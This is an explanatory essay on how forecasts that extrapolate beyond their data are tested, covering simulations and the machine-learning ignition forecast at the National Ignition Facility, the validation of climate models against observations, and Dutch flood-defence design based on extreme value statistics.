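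Clark, Hinkel and colleagues (2012), in *Detailed Implosion Modeling of DT-Layered Experiments on the National Ignition Facility*, tried to reproduce seven of the shots in simulations. They adjusted the X-rays in each simulation until the speed of the shock waves, the path of the imploding shell and the time of peak fusion matched measurements. They also included the measured roughness of each capsule and flaws in its ice. Most other observations agreed with the two-dimensional simulations, but the measured yields were usually five to ten times lower than the simulated ones.

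Modellers had calibrated the X-rays to match the shock speeds, so the match was no evidence that the physics was right. Clark and colleagues warned that the adjusted X-rays stood in for whatever the simulations lacked, and that other adjustments would also have fitted. Crandall reported that modellers had needed to change the X-ray flux by up to 60%, though a better description of the ablator had recently reduced this to about 20%.

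### Where the missing yield went

One cause was mixing. Yields fell steeply once the shell moved faster than about 300 kilometres per second, apparently because ablator material was getting into the fuel. The design called for 370 kilometres per second. In warhead designers' terms, the margin was negative, because the simulations had wrongly predicted the speed at which yields would drop.

Another cause was the "tent", a thin plastic membrane that held the capsule in position. Clark and colleagues included it in their model and judged from simulations that it hardly affected the implosion's final shape. In 2016, however, Clark's group published more detailed simulations, which Kustowski and colleagues reproduce in their slides, and found that the tent had been the largest single problem in a March 2012 shot.

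| March 2012 shot | Neutrons produced (hundreds of trillions) | Reduction from ideal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation of a perfect implosion | 330 | none |
| With surface roughness only | about 66 | 5-fold |
| With uneven X-rays only | 39 | 8-fold |
| With the tent only | 22 | 15-fold |
| All known faults, two dimensions | 11 | 30-fold |
| All known faults, three dimensions | 6.0 | about 50-fold |
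| Measured | 4.2 | about 80-fold |

If the three faults had reduced the yield independently, together they would have reduced it 600-fold. The two-dimensional simulation of all three gave a 30-fold reduction, so studying each fault alone would not have revealed the total. The three-dimensional simulation came close to the measured yield, but the modellers already knew that yield. The ranking of the faults also changed with the design. In a September 2013 shot with a different laser pulse, uneven X-rays did more damage than the tent.

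A government review of May 2016, quoted by Physics Today, concluded that the codes were "not capturing the necessary physics to make such predictions with confidence". It said the campaign had failed because this was not appreciated and because the science was poorly managed. The reviewers could not say whether NIF would ever ignite a capsule. Bodner, who had rightly doubted the campaign, said the report confirmed his prediction. He also argued that glass lasers like NIF wouldn't work, which turned out to be wrong.

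### A decade of nearby experiments

NIF's scientists repeatedly changed the design and fired again. A different pulse shape made implosions more stable, and by 2013 alpha particles were measurably heating the fuel. Diamond capsules and less gas in the hohlraum had improved the results further by 2017, and larger capsules followed. In August 2021 one shot released 1.35 MJ from 1.9 MJ of laser light, a gain of 0.7.

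The team then repeated that shot several times and found the design extremely sensitive to small differences in the capsule and the laser pulse. The sensitivity was disappointing for anyone who wanted ignition, but the repeats helped forecasting by showing how much the yield varied between shots meant to be identical.

For the next design, the laser team raised the energy by 8%, to 2.05 MJ. The designers used traditional methods to thicken the ablator and adjust the symmetry of the implosion. A separate group used machine learning only to forecast the result.

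### How the group made its forecast

Brian Spears and colleagues published their method in Science in 2025. Talks by the same group describe the version they used before the shot, which worked as follows:

1. They simulated the August 2021 design many times. Kruse, Kur and colleagues, in *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations*, report tens of thousands of two-dimensional runs by October 2022. The runs differed in eight inputs, including the strength and duration of the X-rays, the lopsidedness of the implosion and the amount of ablator mixed into the fuel.
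2. They trained a neural network on about 30,000 runs to imitate the simulation code. The next step needs about a million evaluations, far too many for the code itself.
3. They worked backwards from each real shot. Scientists can't easily observe the eight inputs, but they can measure results such as the yield, temperature and shape of the hot spot. Bayes' rule, p(x|y) ∝ p(y|x)·p(x), gives the probability of the inputs x once the measurements y are known. The answer for each shot is a range of input combinations that could have produced it.
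4. They pooled the shots into one probability distribution, which describes what tends to go wrong at NIF and which faults tend to occur together.
5. They adapted the network to the new design. With perhaps two weeks before a shot, they couldn't run another 30,000 simulations, so they ran a few dozen at carefully chosen points and retrained the network on those.
6. They passed the distribution of faults, slightly modified for the new design, through the retrained network. The share of outcomes above 2.05 MJ was the probability of ignition.

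The method requires the simulations to predict correctly how a given fault changes the yield, which is less than the campaign had required of them. It also assumes that the new design will have much the same faults as the old one. That assumption is reasonable after an 8% increase in energy but would be much less reasonable after a tenfold increase.

The data were still limited. Kustowski and colleagues name four shots behind the distribution and list seven kinds of measurement, which gives 28 numbers, while a full description of how eight inputs vary together has 36 separate entries, not counting their averages. The simulations and the experts' prior judgements must have supplied the rest. Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues say in *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments* that the forecast's spread covers experimental uncertainty, those prior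 judgements, design changes and variation between shots. The spread could still fail to cover physics that first appears in a new design and that the simulations leave out.

### The forecast was about 50%

NIF fired the shot shortly after 1 a.m. on 5 December 2022. The shot released 3.15 MJ from 2.05 MJ of laser energy, a gain of 1.5.

Accounts of the forecast give different probabilities. The Science paper gives 74%, as reported in Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives 50.2%. According to the same article, the group finished its analysis in late November and showed it to senior managers a few days before the shot. Kustowski and colleagues give 48%, and the abstract of a talk at Imperial College London gives around 50% a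 week before the shot. The laboratory's director, Kim Budil, told reporters eight days after the shot that the chance had been "better than 50%".

The figure fixed before the shot was therefore about 50%. The 74% figure seems to come from later work, since Kelli Humbird, one of the forecasters, told Gizmodo that subsequent changes to the model's physics had moved its predictions from 50% to 70%. Gizmodo describes this as an increase in accuracy, and the revised model may be better, but its makers knew by then that the capsule had ignited, so 74% is not an out-of-sample prediction. The group did not publish the 50% figure in advance, so the evidence for its timing is the laboratory's own account, though several versions of that account agree.

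A single ignition does little to test either forecast, because it is only about 1.5 times as likely under a 74% forecast as under a 50% one. The yield is more informative. A 50% chance of exceeding 2.05 MJ puts the median forecast near 2.05 MJ, so the actual yield of 3.15 MJ was on the high side. Spears recalled that it lay towards the upper end of the range to which the group had given 50% probability. The comparison with the 2021 design is less settled, because the laboratory gives that design a 17.3% chance of ignition, while Kustowski and colleagues give it 7%.

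Humbird said that one good prediction doesn't validate a model. The group went on to forecast further shots, and Kustowski and colleagues wrote in their slides that those shots "validated the predictions". In their abstract, they wrote more cautiously that the later shots "begin to form a validation set". They put the chance of ignition between 74% and 93% for three designs that nobody had yet fired. The ranges of predicted yield were wide, and for one design the middle half of the forecast ran from 1.9 to 8.6 MJ.

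AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026), which summarises a review by John Lindl and colleagues, credits the progress since 2012 to three-dimensional simulations, better diagnostics, steadier improvement in capsule quality and more laser energy. The most important difference for the forecast was probably that the group had a decade of similar experiments to draw on, including repeats of almost the same design. The forecast's success is good evidence for short extrapolations from a well-measured starting point, but it does not justify the much longer extrapolation from Nova to NIF.

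### Yields since 2022

NIF's record shot, on 7 April 2025, produced 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser energy, a gain of 4.13 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). The record still stood in March 2026. The same design had produced 5.0 MJ about six weeks before the record shot, and the laboratory attributes the improvement to a better target and better laser delivery. The yield can still differ by 70% from one shot of a design to the next.

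Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, reports that NIF has temporarily limited its laser to 1.9 MJ because of damage to the optics. An upgrade planned for 2032 would raise the maximum to 2.6 MJ, and the laboratory expects yields above 30 MJ. This would test the simulations again, because the expected yield is about three and a half times the record, with 25% more laser energy than the record shot used.

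### What the failure says about warhead codes

Officials did not think the failed campaign cast doubt on the stockpile. Christopher Deeney, then a senior stewardship official at NNSA, conceded in Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012) that accurate fusion codes would have led to ignition. But he said scientists could check the weapon codes against many past nuclear tests. The fusion codes had no such record in 2009, because nobody had yet ignited a capsule in a laboratory.

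Crandall told Physics Today in 2016 that the failure at NIF had made weapons scientists more cautious about extrapolating from nuclear test data, and he considered this caution extremely important. Bodner objected to any such inference. He argued that conditions at NIF differ fundamentally from those in a weapon, and that extrapolating from one to the other would be "outrageously irresponsible". If he is right, little can be inferred about warheads from either NIF's failures or its successes.

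Deeney's argument is convincing for warheads that closely resemble the ones tested, but weaker for the ageing warheads that worried Hopkins and Sharp. The simulations by Clark and colleagues matched the measured shocks and timing but still gave the wrong yield. Designers could make a similar mistake if their codes reproduced measurements of an aged warhead's materials and components, and they took this as proof that the codes would also predict the explosion correctly.

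## Validating climate models on a single Earth

Climate scientists want to know how the Earth will respond to carbon dioxide levels well above any that instruments have recorded in the atmosphere. They can't rerun the Earth when a forecast fails, whereas the National Ignition Campaign's scientists could change the capsule and fire again. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until decades after people have made the decisions that depend on it.

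### What a model calculates and what it approximates

A physics-based climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of cells and simulates them in short time steps. At each step it solves equations for the motion of air and water and for the conservation of mass and energy, and calculates how sunlight and infrared radiation pass through the air.

A climate model's grid cells are often about 100 kilometres across, so clouds, thunderstorms and turbulence are too small for the grid to resolve. Models represent them with parameterisations, formulas that estimate their combined effect from average conditions in the cell. Modellers fit many of these formulas to limited observations. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) warns that models risk overfitting to the present climate as they become more complex. Finer grids create a new difficulty, because a 10-kilometre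 model resolves part of a storm, while many older formulas assume that it resolves none.

Clouds reflect sunlight and also trap infrared radiation. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2025) identifies uncertainty about how clouds will change as the main reason scientists disagree about how sensitive the climate is.

Climate models don't conserve energy perfectly. In *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026) examined long runs with constant pre-industrial conditions, where incoming and outgoing energy should balance. In some models the two differed by more than 3 watts per square metre (W/m²), while the largest yearly imbalance that satellites have measured on Earth is 1.8 W/m². They subtract each model's error before comparing the model with observations.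 The error stays nearly constant over 500 simulated years, which supports the correction, though those runs include no warming.

### Forcing and the two measures of warming

Radiative forcing, F, is the change in the Earth's energy budget that an outside cause produces before the surface warms in response. For carbon dioxide, F is roughly 5.35 × ln(C/C₀) W/m², where C₀ is the starting concentration and C is the new one. Every doubling therefore adds about 3.7 W/m².

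As the surface warms by ΔT, it sends more energy back to space. Leaving out natural variability, the remaining imbalance N is

N = F + λΔT

where λ, the feedback parameter, is negative in a stable climate. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes, once N has returned to zero, so it equals −3.7/λ. If λ is −1.2 W/m² per degree, the sensitivity is 3.1°C. Moving λ by 0.4 in one direction lowers this to 2.3°C, while moving it by 0.4 in the other direction raises it to 4.6°C. A modest error about clouds can therefore make a large difference at the high end.

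The transient climate response is the warming a simulation has reached when carbon dioxide, rising by 1% a year, doubles after about 70 years. It is smaller than the equilibrium sensitivity because the ocean is still absorbing heat. With an equilibrium sensitivity of 3°C and a transient response of 1.8°C, the equation gives an imbalance of about 1.5 W/m² at doubling. *Analytical insights into the transient climate response* (Chtirkova, 2026) finds that the climate takes thousands of years to approach a steady state, and that over about a century the actual temperature falls further behind the one it would eventually reach.

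Those 3°C and 1.8°C figures are best estimates from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its "very likely" ranges, which should have a 90% chance of containing the true value, are 2 to 5°C for equilibrium sensitivity and 1.2 to 2.4°C for the transient response.

### Checks against the past

In a hindcast, modellers run a model over past decades with the greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions that actually occurred, and compare the output with records. But they usually knew those records when they built the model. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues note in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (2026) that modellers have tuned most models, directly or indirectly, to observed temperatures and Earth's net energy imbalance. A match to those quantities is therefore little evidence that the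 model is right.

A model can also produce a good hindcast because its errors cancel. Aerosols, small airborne particles that mostly come from pollution, reflect sunlight and cool the planet by an uncertain amount. Suppose greenhouse gases have added 3 W/m² of forcing. A model with a transient response of 1.5°C and an aerosol forcing of −0.5 W/m² gives about 1°C of past warming. So does a model with a response of 2.5°C and an aerosol forcing of −1.5 W/m². If greenhouse forcing then rises to 5 W/m² and the aerosols disappear, the first model predicts 2.0°C of warming and the second 3.4°C.

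The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo provided a sharper test. It put a reflective haze into the stratosphere, which reduced the sunlight reaching the ground and cooled the surface for about two years. Watson-Parris and colleagues check whether a model reproduces both effects together, since it could match one by accident. But modellers know this result too, and a machine-learning model trained on historical data may simply memorise it. The haze also cleared before the deep ocean could respond much, so the eruption is a better test of fast processes than of warming over a century.

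Ancient climates offer much larger changes to test models against. At the Last Glacial Maximum, 21,000 years ago, carbon dioxide was about 190 parts per million and the world was 5 to 7°C colder than now. A model that is too sensitive simulates an even colder world. Watson-Parris and colleagues cite evidence that models with equilibrium sensitivities above 5°C or below 2°C produce past climates that conflict with the geological record.

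That record consists of proxies such as pollen and the chemistry of marine sediments, which have wide error bars. By the formula above, the lower carbon dioxide accounts for only about −2.1 W/m², or 1.7°C of cooling at a sensitivity of 3°C. Most of the rest has to come from ice sheets and other changes whose forcing scientists estimate separately. For periods more than 800,000 years ago, Watson-Parris and colleagues consider even the greenhouse gas levels too uncertain for a fair test.

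### Ensembles and emergent constraints

Climate scientists also compare models with one another, using two kinds of ensemble. In the first, they run one model many times from slightly different starting conditions to measure the spread that comes from chance, which is aleatory uncertainty. In the second, they run many models under the same conditions to see how much the models' physics differs, which gives a partial view of epistemic uncertainty.

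Comparing climate models gives only a partial view because modelling groups share code and ideas, and some contribute several versions of one model. Thirty models can therefore agree and all be wrong for the same reason. For example, simulations of recent decades tend to show the eastern tropical Pacific warming in a pattern like El Niño, while the real ocean has looked more like La Niña, its cool counterpart. Scientists don't know how much of this mismatch is chance and how much is a shared error.

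An emergent constraint uses the disagreement between models. Researchers look for an observable quantity, such as the warming trend since 1981, that correlates across models with a future one, such as the transient response. They fit a line through the models, find the observed trend on it, and read off the response. The method needs a physical reason for the correlation, and it fails if all the models share a bias in the observable quantity. A few decades in which the real Pacific happens to be cool will also make the climate look less sensitive than it is.

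Bimpiri and colleagues checked one such relation against later data. Models with a larger energy imbalance in 2001–2012 tended to warm more between that period and 2013–2024, and the line fitted to them matched the warming that occurred. Individual runs did much worse. Among runs whose early imbalance matched the observations, one cooled and another warmed more than twice as fast as the Earth did.

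### How 17 old projections turned out

The clearest evidence comes from forecasts old enough to compare with observations. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) searched the literature for projections that gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels. Their main analysis covers 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They also examined the IPCC's 2007 projection but excluded it from the main analysis because ten years of data were too few to draw strong conclusions.

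"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections with observations from each projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. A projection counted as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed trends included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

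This comparison penalises modellers for wrong guesses about emissions, which depend on economies and governments. In eight of the 17 projections, forcing grew clearly faster or slower than it really did. Hausfather and colleagues therefore calculated how much warming each projection gave per unit of forcing, and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied transient response = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

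On this measure 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. Two of the others responded too strongly and one too weakly.

The best-known case is the 1988 projection by James Hansen's group at NASA, which featured in testimony to Congress. The scenario the group thought most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. Forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than real forcing, largely because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons (the family that includes CFCs). The scenario therefore had roughly 21% too much warming per unit of forcing (1.54 ÷ 1.27). This excess is within the uncertainty, but the emissions error explains only about half of the overshoot.

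The correction also improved accuracy less than the jump from 10 to 14 suggests. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. Several projections from the 1970s got the temperature right because two errors cancelled. They ignored the ocean's slow uptake of heat, which made them respond too strongly, and they left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too small. Correcting the forcing left the first error in place, and the score of J. M. Mitchell's 1970 projection fell from 0.91 to 0.41.

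Ross McKitrick, a Canadian economist, made several criticisms in a guest post on climate scientist Judith Curry's blog. His main objection is that year-to-year temperatures scatter around a trend while forcing drifts in a way that ordinary regression can't handle, so regressing one on the other gives falsely precise results. When he used yearly changes instead, the uncertainty became so large that the observations were compatible with both no response and implausibly high ones. He concluded that the records are too short to test the models this way.

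He also pointed out that Pinatubo cooled the early part of the 1988–2017 period, which steepened the observed trend. When he removed the effects of eruptions and El Niño, the trend fell from 0.20 to 0.15°C per decade, compared with 0.28°C in Hansen's middle scenario. In a comment printed with the post, Nic Lewis added that total forcing since 1970 has grown over 50% faster than forcing from carbon dioxide alone. Early models that left out the other gases and still matched the temperature must therefore have been too sensitive.

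Lewis's point is sound, and Hausfather and colleagues make much the same one about the 1970s models. McKitrick's statistical argument is weaker. He concedes that using yearly changes discards information about long-run effects, which are the effects in question. Hausfather and colleagues have a physical reason to expect a nearly linear relation when forcing changes slowly, and they acknowledge that it breaks down when forcing changes abruptly or levels off, as it did in another of Hansen's scenarios. Removing Pinatubo makes the 1988 projection look worse, but by McKitrick's test the trends with and without the adjustment do not differ significantly.

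Climate models have had a real out-of-sample success with one quantity, global average warming. Models with very different amounts of detail predicted it fairly well, some of them when many people thought the world had been cooling. Some of those models were only a few equations about energy, so their success is little evidence that today's much larger models get clouds or regional rainfall right.

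### The models that ran too hot

Modelling groups run shared experiments through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, whose sixth phase, CMIP6, supplied the models for the IPCC's 2021 report. Although these models matched most large-scale features of the present climate better than the previous generation had, their projections of future warming varied more and were higher on average. Their equilibrium sensitivities ranged from 1.9 to 5.6°C.

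Before its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC usually gave each model equal weight. In that report, it used observed warming and other evidence to set its range for future global temperature, which reduced the influence of the hottest models. In nearly all the published emergent constraints, which use observations to narrow the range of model projections, past temperature trends ruled out the fastest-warming models.

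Other evidence counted against particular models. The American model CESM2 has an equilibrium sensitivity of about 5.2°C, and its simulation of the Last Glacial Maximum was too cold. Researchers traced its high sensitivity to flaws in its microphysics, the formulas for cloud droplets and ice crystals. Such evidence is a stronger reason to distrust a model than a poor match to a few decades of temperatures, which may partly reflect chance.

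### The dispute over Earth's energy imbalance

Since 2001, NASA's CERES satellites have continuously recorded Earth's energy imbalance, N. Their raw readings are off by several W/m², so analysts adjust them to agree with measurements of ocean heat from 2005 to 2015. This adjustment sets the level of the imbalance, while the trend comes from the satellites. Forster, Rosen and colleagues (2026), in *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming*, report that the ten-year average reached a record in 2025. Every model that Watson-Parris and colleagues scored underpredicted the increase between 2015 and 2024 by about half.

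Myhre and colleagues found no clear relation across models between sensitivity and the trend in the net imbalance, so that trend alone does not establish that the climate is more sensitive than in the models. They found a relation only after separating the trends in infrared radiation and absorbed sunlight. As the planet warms, it emits more infrared radiation, which reduces the imbalance, but it also absorbs more sunlight as snow, ice and some clouds decline, which increases it. In sensitive models both trends are strong and largely cancel, while in the least sensitive models both are weak.

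The satellites show two strong trends, and models with sensitivities of 2.93°C or less fell outside the observed range. A sensitivity of 2.5°C would fit only if models understated the warming effect of declining aerosol pollution by at least half, which Myhre and colleagues think unlikely. But absorbed sunlight increased more per degree of warming in the observations than in any of the models, so the more sensitive ones don't fully reproduce the data either.

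Bimpiri and colleagues instead looked at the average size of the imbalance over 2001–2025. Thirteen of 30 models agreed with the satellites, and those with sensitivities between 3 and 5°C fitted best. Most models still underestimated the trend. Some of the agreement on size therefore again comes from cancelling errors, since the models tend to be too high early in the period and too low later. One Korean model, KACE-1-0-G, came very close to the observed trend, but probably only because its output jumps upwards where the historical run ends and the future scenario begins.

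Bimpiri and colleagues can't say whether the trend error comes from the models' physics, their aerosol inputs or natural swings in the Pacific. They lean towards natural swings or wrong inputs, because too low a sensitivity alone would not make the models start too high. Both studies are evidence against sensitivities much below 3°C but leave more doubt about the top of the range.

Gyuleva and colleagues used emergent constraints to estimate the transient climate response. Temperatures from 1981 to 2024 gave a range of 1.2 to 2.2°C, while the sunlight and infrared trends from 2001 to 2024 gave 1.8 to 3.0°C. No model matched both sets of observations. Filtering out natural variability raised the best temperature-based estimate by only 0.1°C. Using temperatures from 2001 onwards brought the two estimates closer, and the team proposed a range of 1.9 to 2.6°C from the overlap.

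The more two lines of evidence disagree, the narrower the overlap between their ranges. If the two ranges had barely overlapped, this method would have given an almost exact answer. The proposed range is therefore better read as an argument for raising the estimate than as a 90% interval. The radiation trends also explain only about half of the variation in transient response between models.

In *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, Aris (2026) quotes two outside scientists. Drew Shindell of Duke University welcomed the filtering but was not yet convinced that radiation trends are a good way to judge models. Steven Sherwood of the University of New South Wales called the conclusion plausible and said that a better answer would need better models. Aris writes that the discarded models were right, but Gyuleva and colleagues claim only that these models have become harder to exclude. Aris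 also adds 25% to a projection of 2.6°C by 2100, which gives 3.25°C. This also scales up warming that has already been measured, so the proper adjustment is probably smaller.

Longer records don't settle the matter. Wu (2025) finds that the models' average imbalance since 1880 agrees with observations within the uncertainties, and that models with a weak response to aerosols fit better. But the energy budgets before and after 1980 imply very different amounts of future warming. *Constraints on climate change stabilization based on observations of Earth's energy imbalance* concludes that the Earth's heating rate is very unlikely to start falling before the early 2040s even with low emissions, over ten years later than the unadjusted models suggest.

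### A test that holds back the last decade

Hausfather and colleagues could score projections only long after better models had replaced them. ClimateBench v2, a protocol from Watson-Parris and colleagues, is meant to shorten this wait. Historical runs for CMIP6 ended in 2014, so the years since then are a largely out-of-sample test of models that scientists still use. The three-tier protocol also covers models that learn from data, and its target is regional temperature and rainfall in 2050.

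**Tier I** checks basic physics. Under constant conditions, a model's energy budget must balance to within 0.5 W/m². When carbon dioxide quadruples, land must warm more than ocean, and the Arctic must warm at least 1.5 times as much as the globe. Many existing models fail at least one test, and only 7 of the 60 examined had published all the required output.

**Tier II** compares models with observations from 2015 onwards, which developers may not use for training or tuning. Each model must supply at least three runs, and the score for M runs x₁ to x_M against an observation y is

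(1/M) Σ|xₘ − y| − [1/(2M(M−1))] Σ|xₘ − xₙ|

where the second sum covers all ordered pairs of different runs. Lower is better. The first term penalises distance from the observation, and the second gives credit for spread. If the observed warming is 0.6°C, runs of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5°C score 0.13, while runs of 0.39, 0.40 and 0.41°C score 0.19. Both sets have the same average, but the second was overconfident.

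At least one CMIP6 model predicted global temperature less accurately than a forecast of no warming. A simple method that scales a fixed regional pattern by global warming beat the median model. Some apparent errors may come from the models' inputs, which omit the 2020 cut in sulphur from ship fuel and the water vapour that the 2022 Hunga Tonga eruption put into the stratosphere.

**Tier III** tests models under conditions further from the present. Models must simulate the Last Glacial Maximum, and can also attempt two warmer periods, 127,000 and 6,000 years ago. Learned models must also take a "perfect-model" test, in which they train on an existing climate model's historical output and then predict its future output, which the organisers hold back. Only the CESM2 version of this test is compulsory, and versions using two less sensitive models are optional. A learned model can do well on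 the present climate by memorising it and still fail in a different one, much as AI weather models can struggle with storms unlike any in their training data. The test should expose this weakness, but success shows only that a model can extrapolate within a simulated world, which may share its errors with other simulations.

Watson-Parris and colleagues estimated how much the held-back decade, 2015–2025, reduces uncertainty about future warming by treating one climate model as the real Earth. Temperatures up to 2014 left the predicted warming by 2050 uncertain by almost 1°C. Adding the held-back decade cut the variance by about half, which narrows the error bar by about 30%. They don't claim that a high score now guarantees accuracy in 2050, and they use the single figure for recent global warming only to flag models that conflict with it. The decade will become a weaker test once developers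 tune new models to it, so the protocol marks such models with an asterisk and adds new observations each year.

### Which predictions deserve confidence

We can have high confidence that predictions of global average warming over the next few decades, for given emissions and aerosols, are accurate to within about a third. They have an out-of-sample track record and depend mainly on an energy budget that scientists understand well. Even the ETH team's higher estimate of the transient response, with a midpoint of 2.25°C, lies within the IPCC's range. We can also have high confidence in some broad patterns, including faster warming over land and in the Arctic, because physical theory explains them and many kinds of models reproduce them.

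Equilibrium sensitivity is less certain, especially its upper end. Watson-Parris and colleagues cite work in which changes to a model substantially altered its equilibrium sensitivity but barely affected its transient response. The eventual warming could therefore remain uncertain even if models forecast warming accurately for decades. Projections of how fast the energy imbalance will grow deserve little confidence while models keep underestimating the observed trend.

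Models simulate regional rainfall even less well. Generations of models have simulated too dry a Sahara for 6,000 years ago, and many produce afternoon storms over land several hours too early. ClimateBench v2 does not yet cover ice sheets, sea level or ecosystems, so a good score on it would be no evidence that a model simulates them well.

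## Designing against floods and storms rarer than the records

Engineers who build a dike or a dam need to know how high the water can get at the site, and climate models are weakest on local detail. Engineers have mostly relied on local measurements instead, fitting a curve to the recorded extremes and extending it to rarer ones.

### The Dutch 10,000-year sea level

On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands and killed 1,836 people there. The sea at Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, reached 3.85 metres above the Dutch reference level, according to *The 1953 Great Flood*. Until then, builders had usually made dikes about half a metre higher than the highest water level on record.

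The government appointed a Delta Committee within three weeks, and the mathematician David van Dantzig worked on the question of how high to build. He started from a pattern that the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder had found in 1939: the yearly probability p that the sea exceeds a height h falls exponentially as h increases. Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, gives the line for Hook of Holland as

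h = 2.03 − 0.75 log₁₀ p

in metres, so every extra 75 centimetres makes an exceedance ten times rarer. On this line the 1953 level has a return period of about 270 years, and the 10,000-year level is 5.03 metres. Reliable readings began only in 1888. The committee was therefore extending some 65 years of data to a return period about 150 times as long.

Van Dantzig conceded that there were "no grounds to assume that this extrapolation will hold in the long run", but he had no better method. The extrapolation could err in either direction. Friction should make the very highest levels rarer than the extrapolated line indicates, but the highest recorded floods tended to lie above it.

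He then looked for the height that minimises the cost of the dike plus the expected cost of future floods. In his simplest version, the government should raise the dike by

X = (1/α) ln(100 p₀Vα / δk)

metres. Here p₀ is the yearly chance that the sea exceeds the present dike, V is the value of everything behind it, k is the cost of each extra metre, and δ is the interest rate in per cent. The slope α measures how quickly the exceedance probability falls with height, and is about 3.1 per metre on his line. Errors in V and k matter little because both are inside a logarithm. Van Dantzig doubled V as a rough allowance for human lives and other losses without a price, which adds only about 23 centimetres. Errors in α matter more. If α were 2.6, the lowest value he considered reasonable, and the line kept the same 10-year level, the 10,000-year level would be 40 centimetres higher.

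Using pessimistic values for every constant, he calculated 6.73 metres at Hook of Holland, but he thought roughly 6 metres would be safe enough. The committee settled on 5 metres. *The 1953 Great Flood* recounts that the committee also agreed to leave any mention of uncertainty about the method out of its report and to avoid detailed probabilities. Its members feared that people would take "once every 125,000 years" to mean that the country was safe for 125,000 years.

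The one-in-10,000 standard applies to the most exposed stretches of coast, and other areas have lower standards, down to one in 250. In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making all diked areas ten times safer. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* describes an improved version of van Dantzig's model, which its developers applied to every ring of dikes in the country. The government accepted the resulting standards as part of its Delta Programme 2015.

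The coastal defences have held so far, but this is weak evidence for the extrapolation. If the true return period of the design level were only 1,000 years, there would still be a 93% chance that the water would not exceed that level in 70 years.

### The theorem about maxima

An exponential tail is one case of a more general result, which Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett found in 1928 and Boris Gnedenko proved in full in 1943. Let Mₙ be the largest of n independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose that constants aₙ > 0 and bₙ exist for which the distribution of (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ approaches a limit as n grows, and that this limit is not concentrated on a single value. The limit must then be a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution:

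G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

wherever the square bracket is positive. G(z) is the probability that the maximum is no higher than z, μ is the location, σ is the scale, and ξ is the shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(z−μ)/σ)).

The theorem does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. A hydrologist who knows nothing about the distribution of daily water levels can still fit a GEV to the highest level of each year, with only three numbers to estimate. The shape matters most for rare events:

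- If ξ is negative, there is an upper limit at μ − σ/ξ that the variable can never exceed.
- If ξ is zero, there is no limit, and the tail falls off exponentially, as Wemelsfelder's line does.
- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. It falls off as a power of the height, so extremes far beyond the record are much more likely.

The theorem assumes that the draws are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, though the result survives short-lived dependence, such as successive high tides in one storm. It also describes the limit as the number of draws behind each maximum goes to infinity, and a year may contain only a few serious storms. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) cites earlier work on 1,750 years of simulated climate, in which the estimated shape parameter kept falling as researchers took maxima over longer blocks, and estimates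 from yearly maxima were biased.

Yearly maxima also discard useful data, because a stormy year may contain three floods larger than the biggest flood of a quiet one. The threshold method keeps every independent event above some high level u. For large u, the excesses approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution, so the chance that a kept event exceeds u by more than y is about (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ), where s is a new scale and ξ is the same shape as before. The threshold needs to be high enough to exclude ordinary events, which the approximation doesn't fit, but low enough to leave enough events to estimate s and ξ.

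### Why a short record cannot settle the shape

Setting G(z) equal to 1 − 1/T gives the level with a return period of T years:

z_T = μ + (σ/ξ){[−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1}

Suppose the yearly highest water level somewhere has a location of 2 metres and a scale of 0.3 metres.

| Shape ξ | 10-year level | 100-year level | 10,000-year level | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 2.6 m | 3.1 m | 3.8 m | 5.0 m |
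| 0 | 2.7 m | 3.4 m | 4.8 m | none |
| 0.1 | 2.8 m | 3.8 m | 6.5 m | none |

The three curves are nearly the same at 10 years but 2.7 metres apart at 10,000 years. If engineers assume a shape parameter of zero and build to 4.8 metres, but the true value is 0.1, they have built for a return period of about 700 years instead of 10,000.

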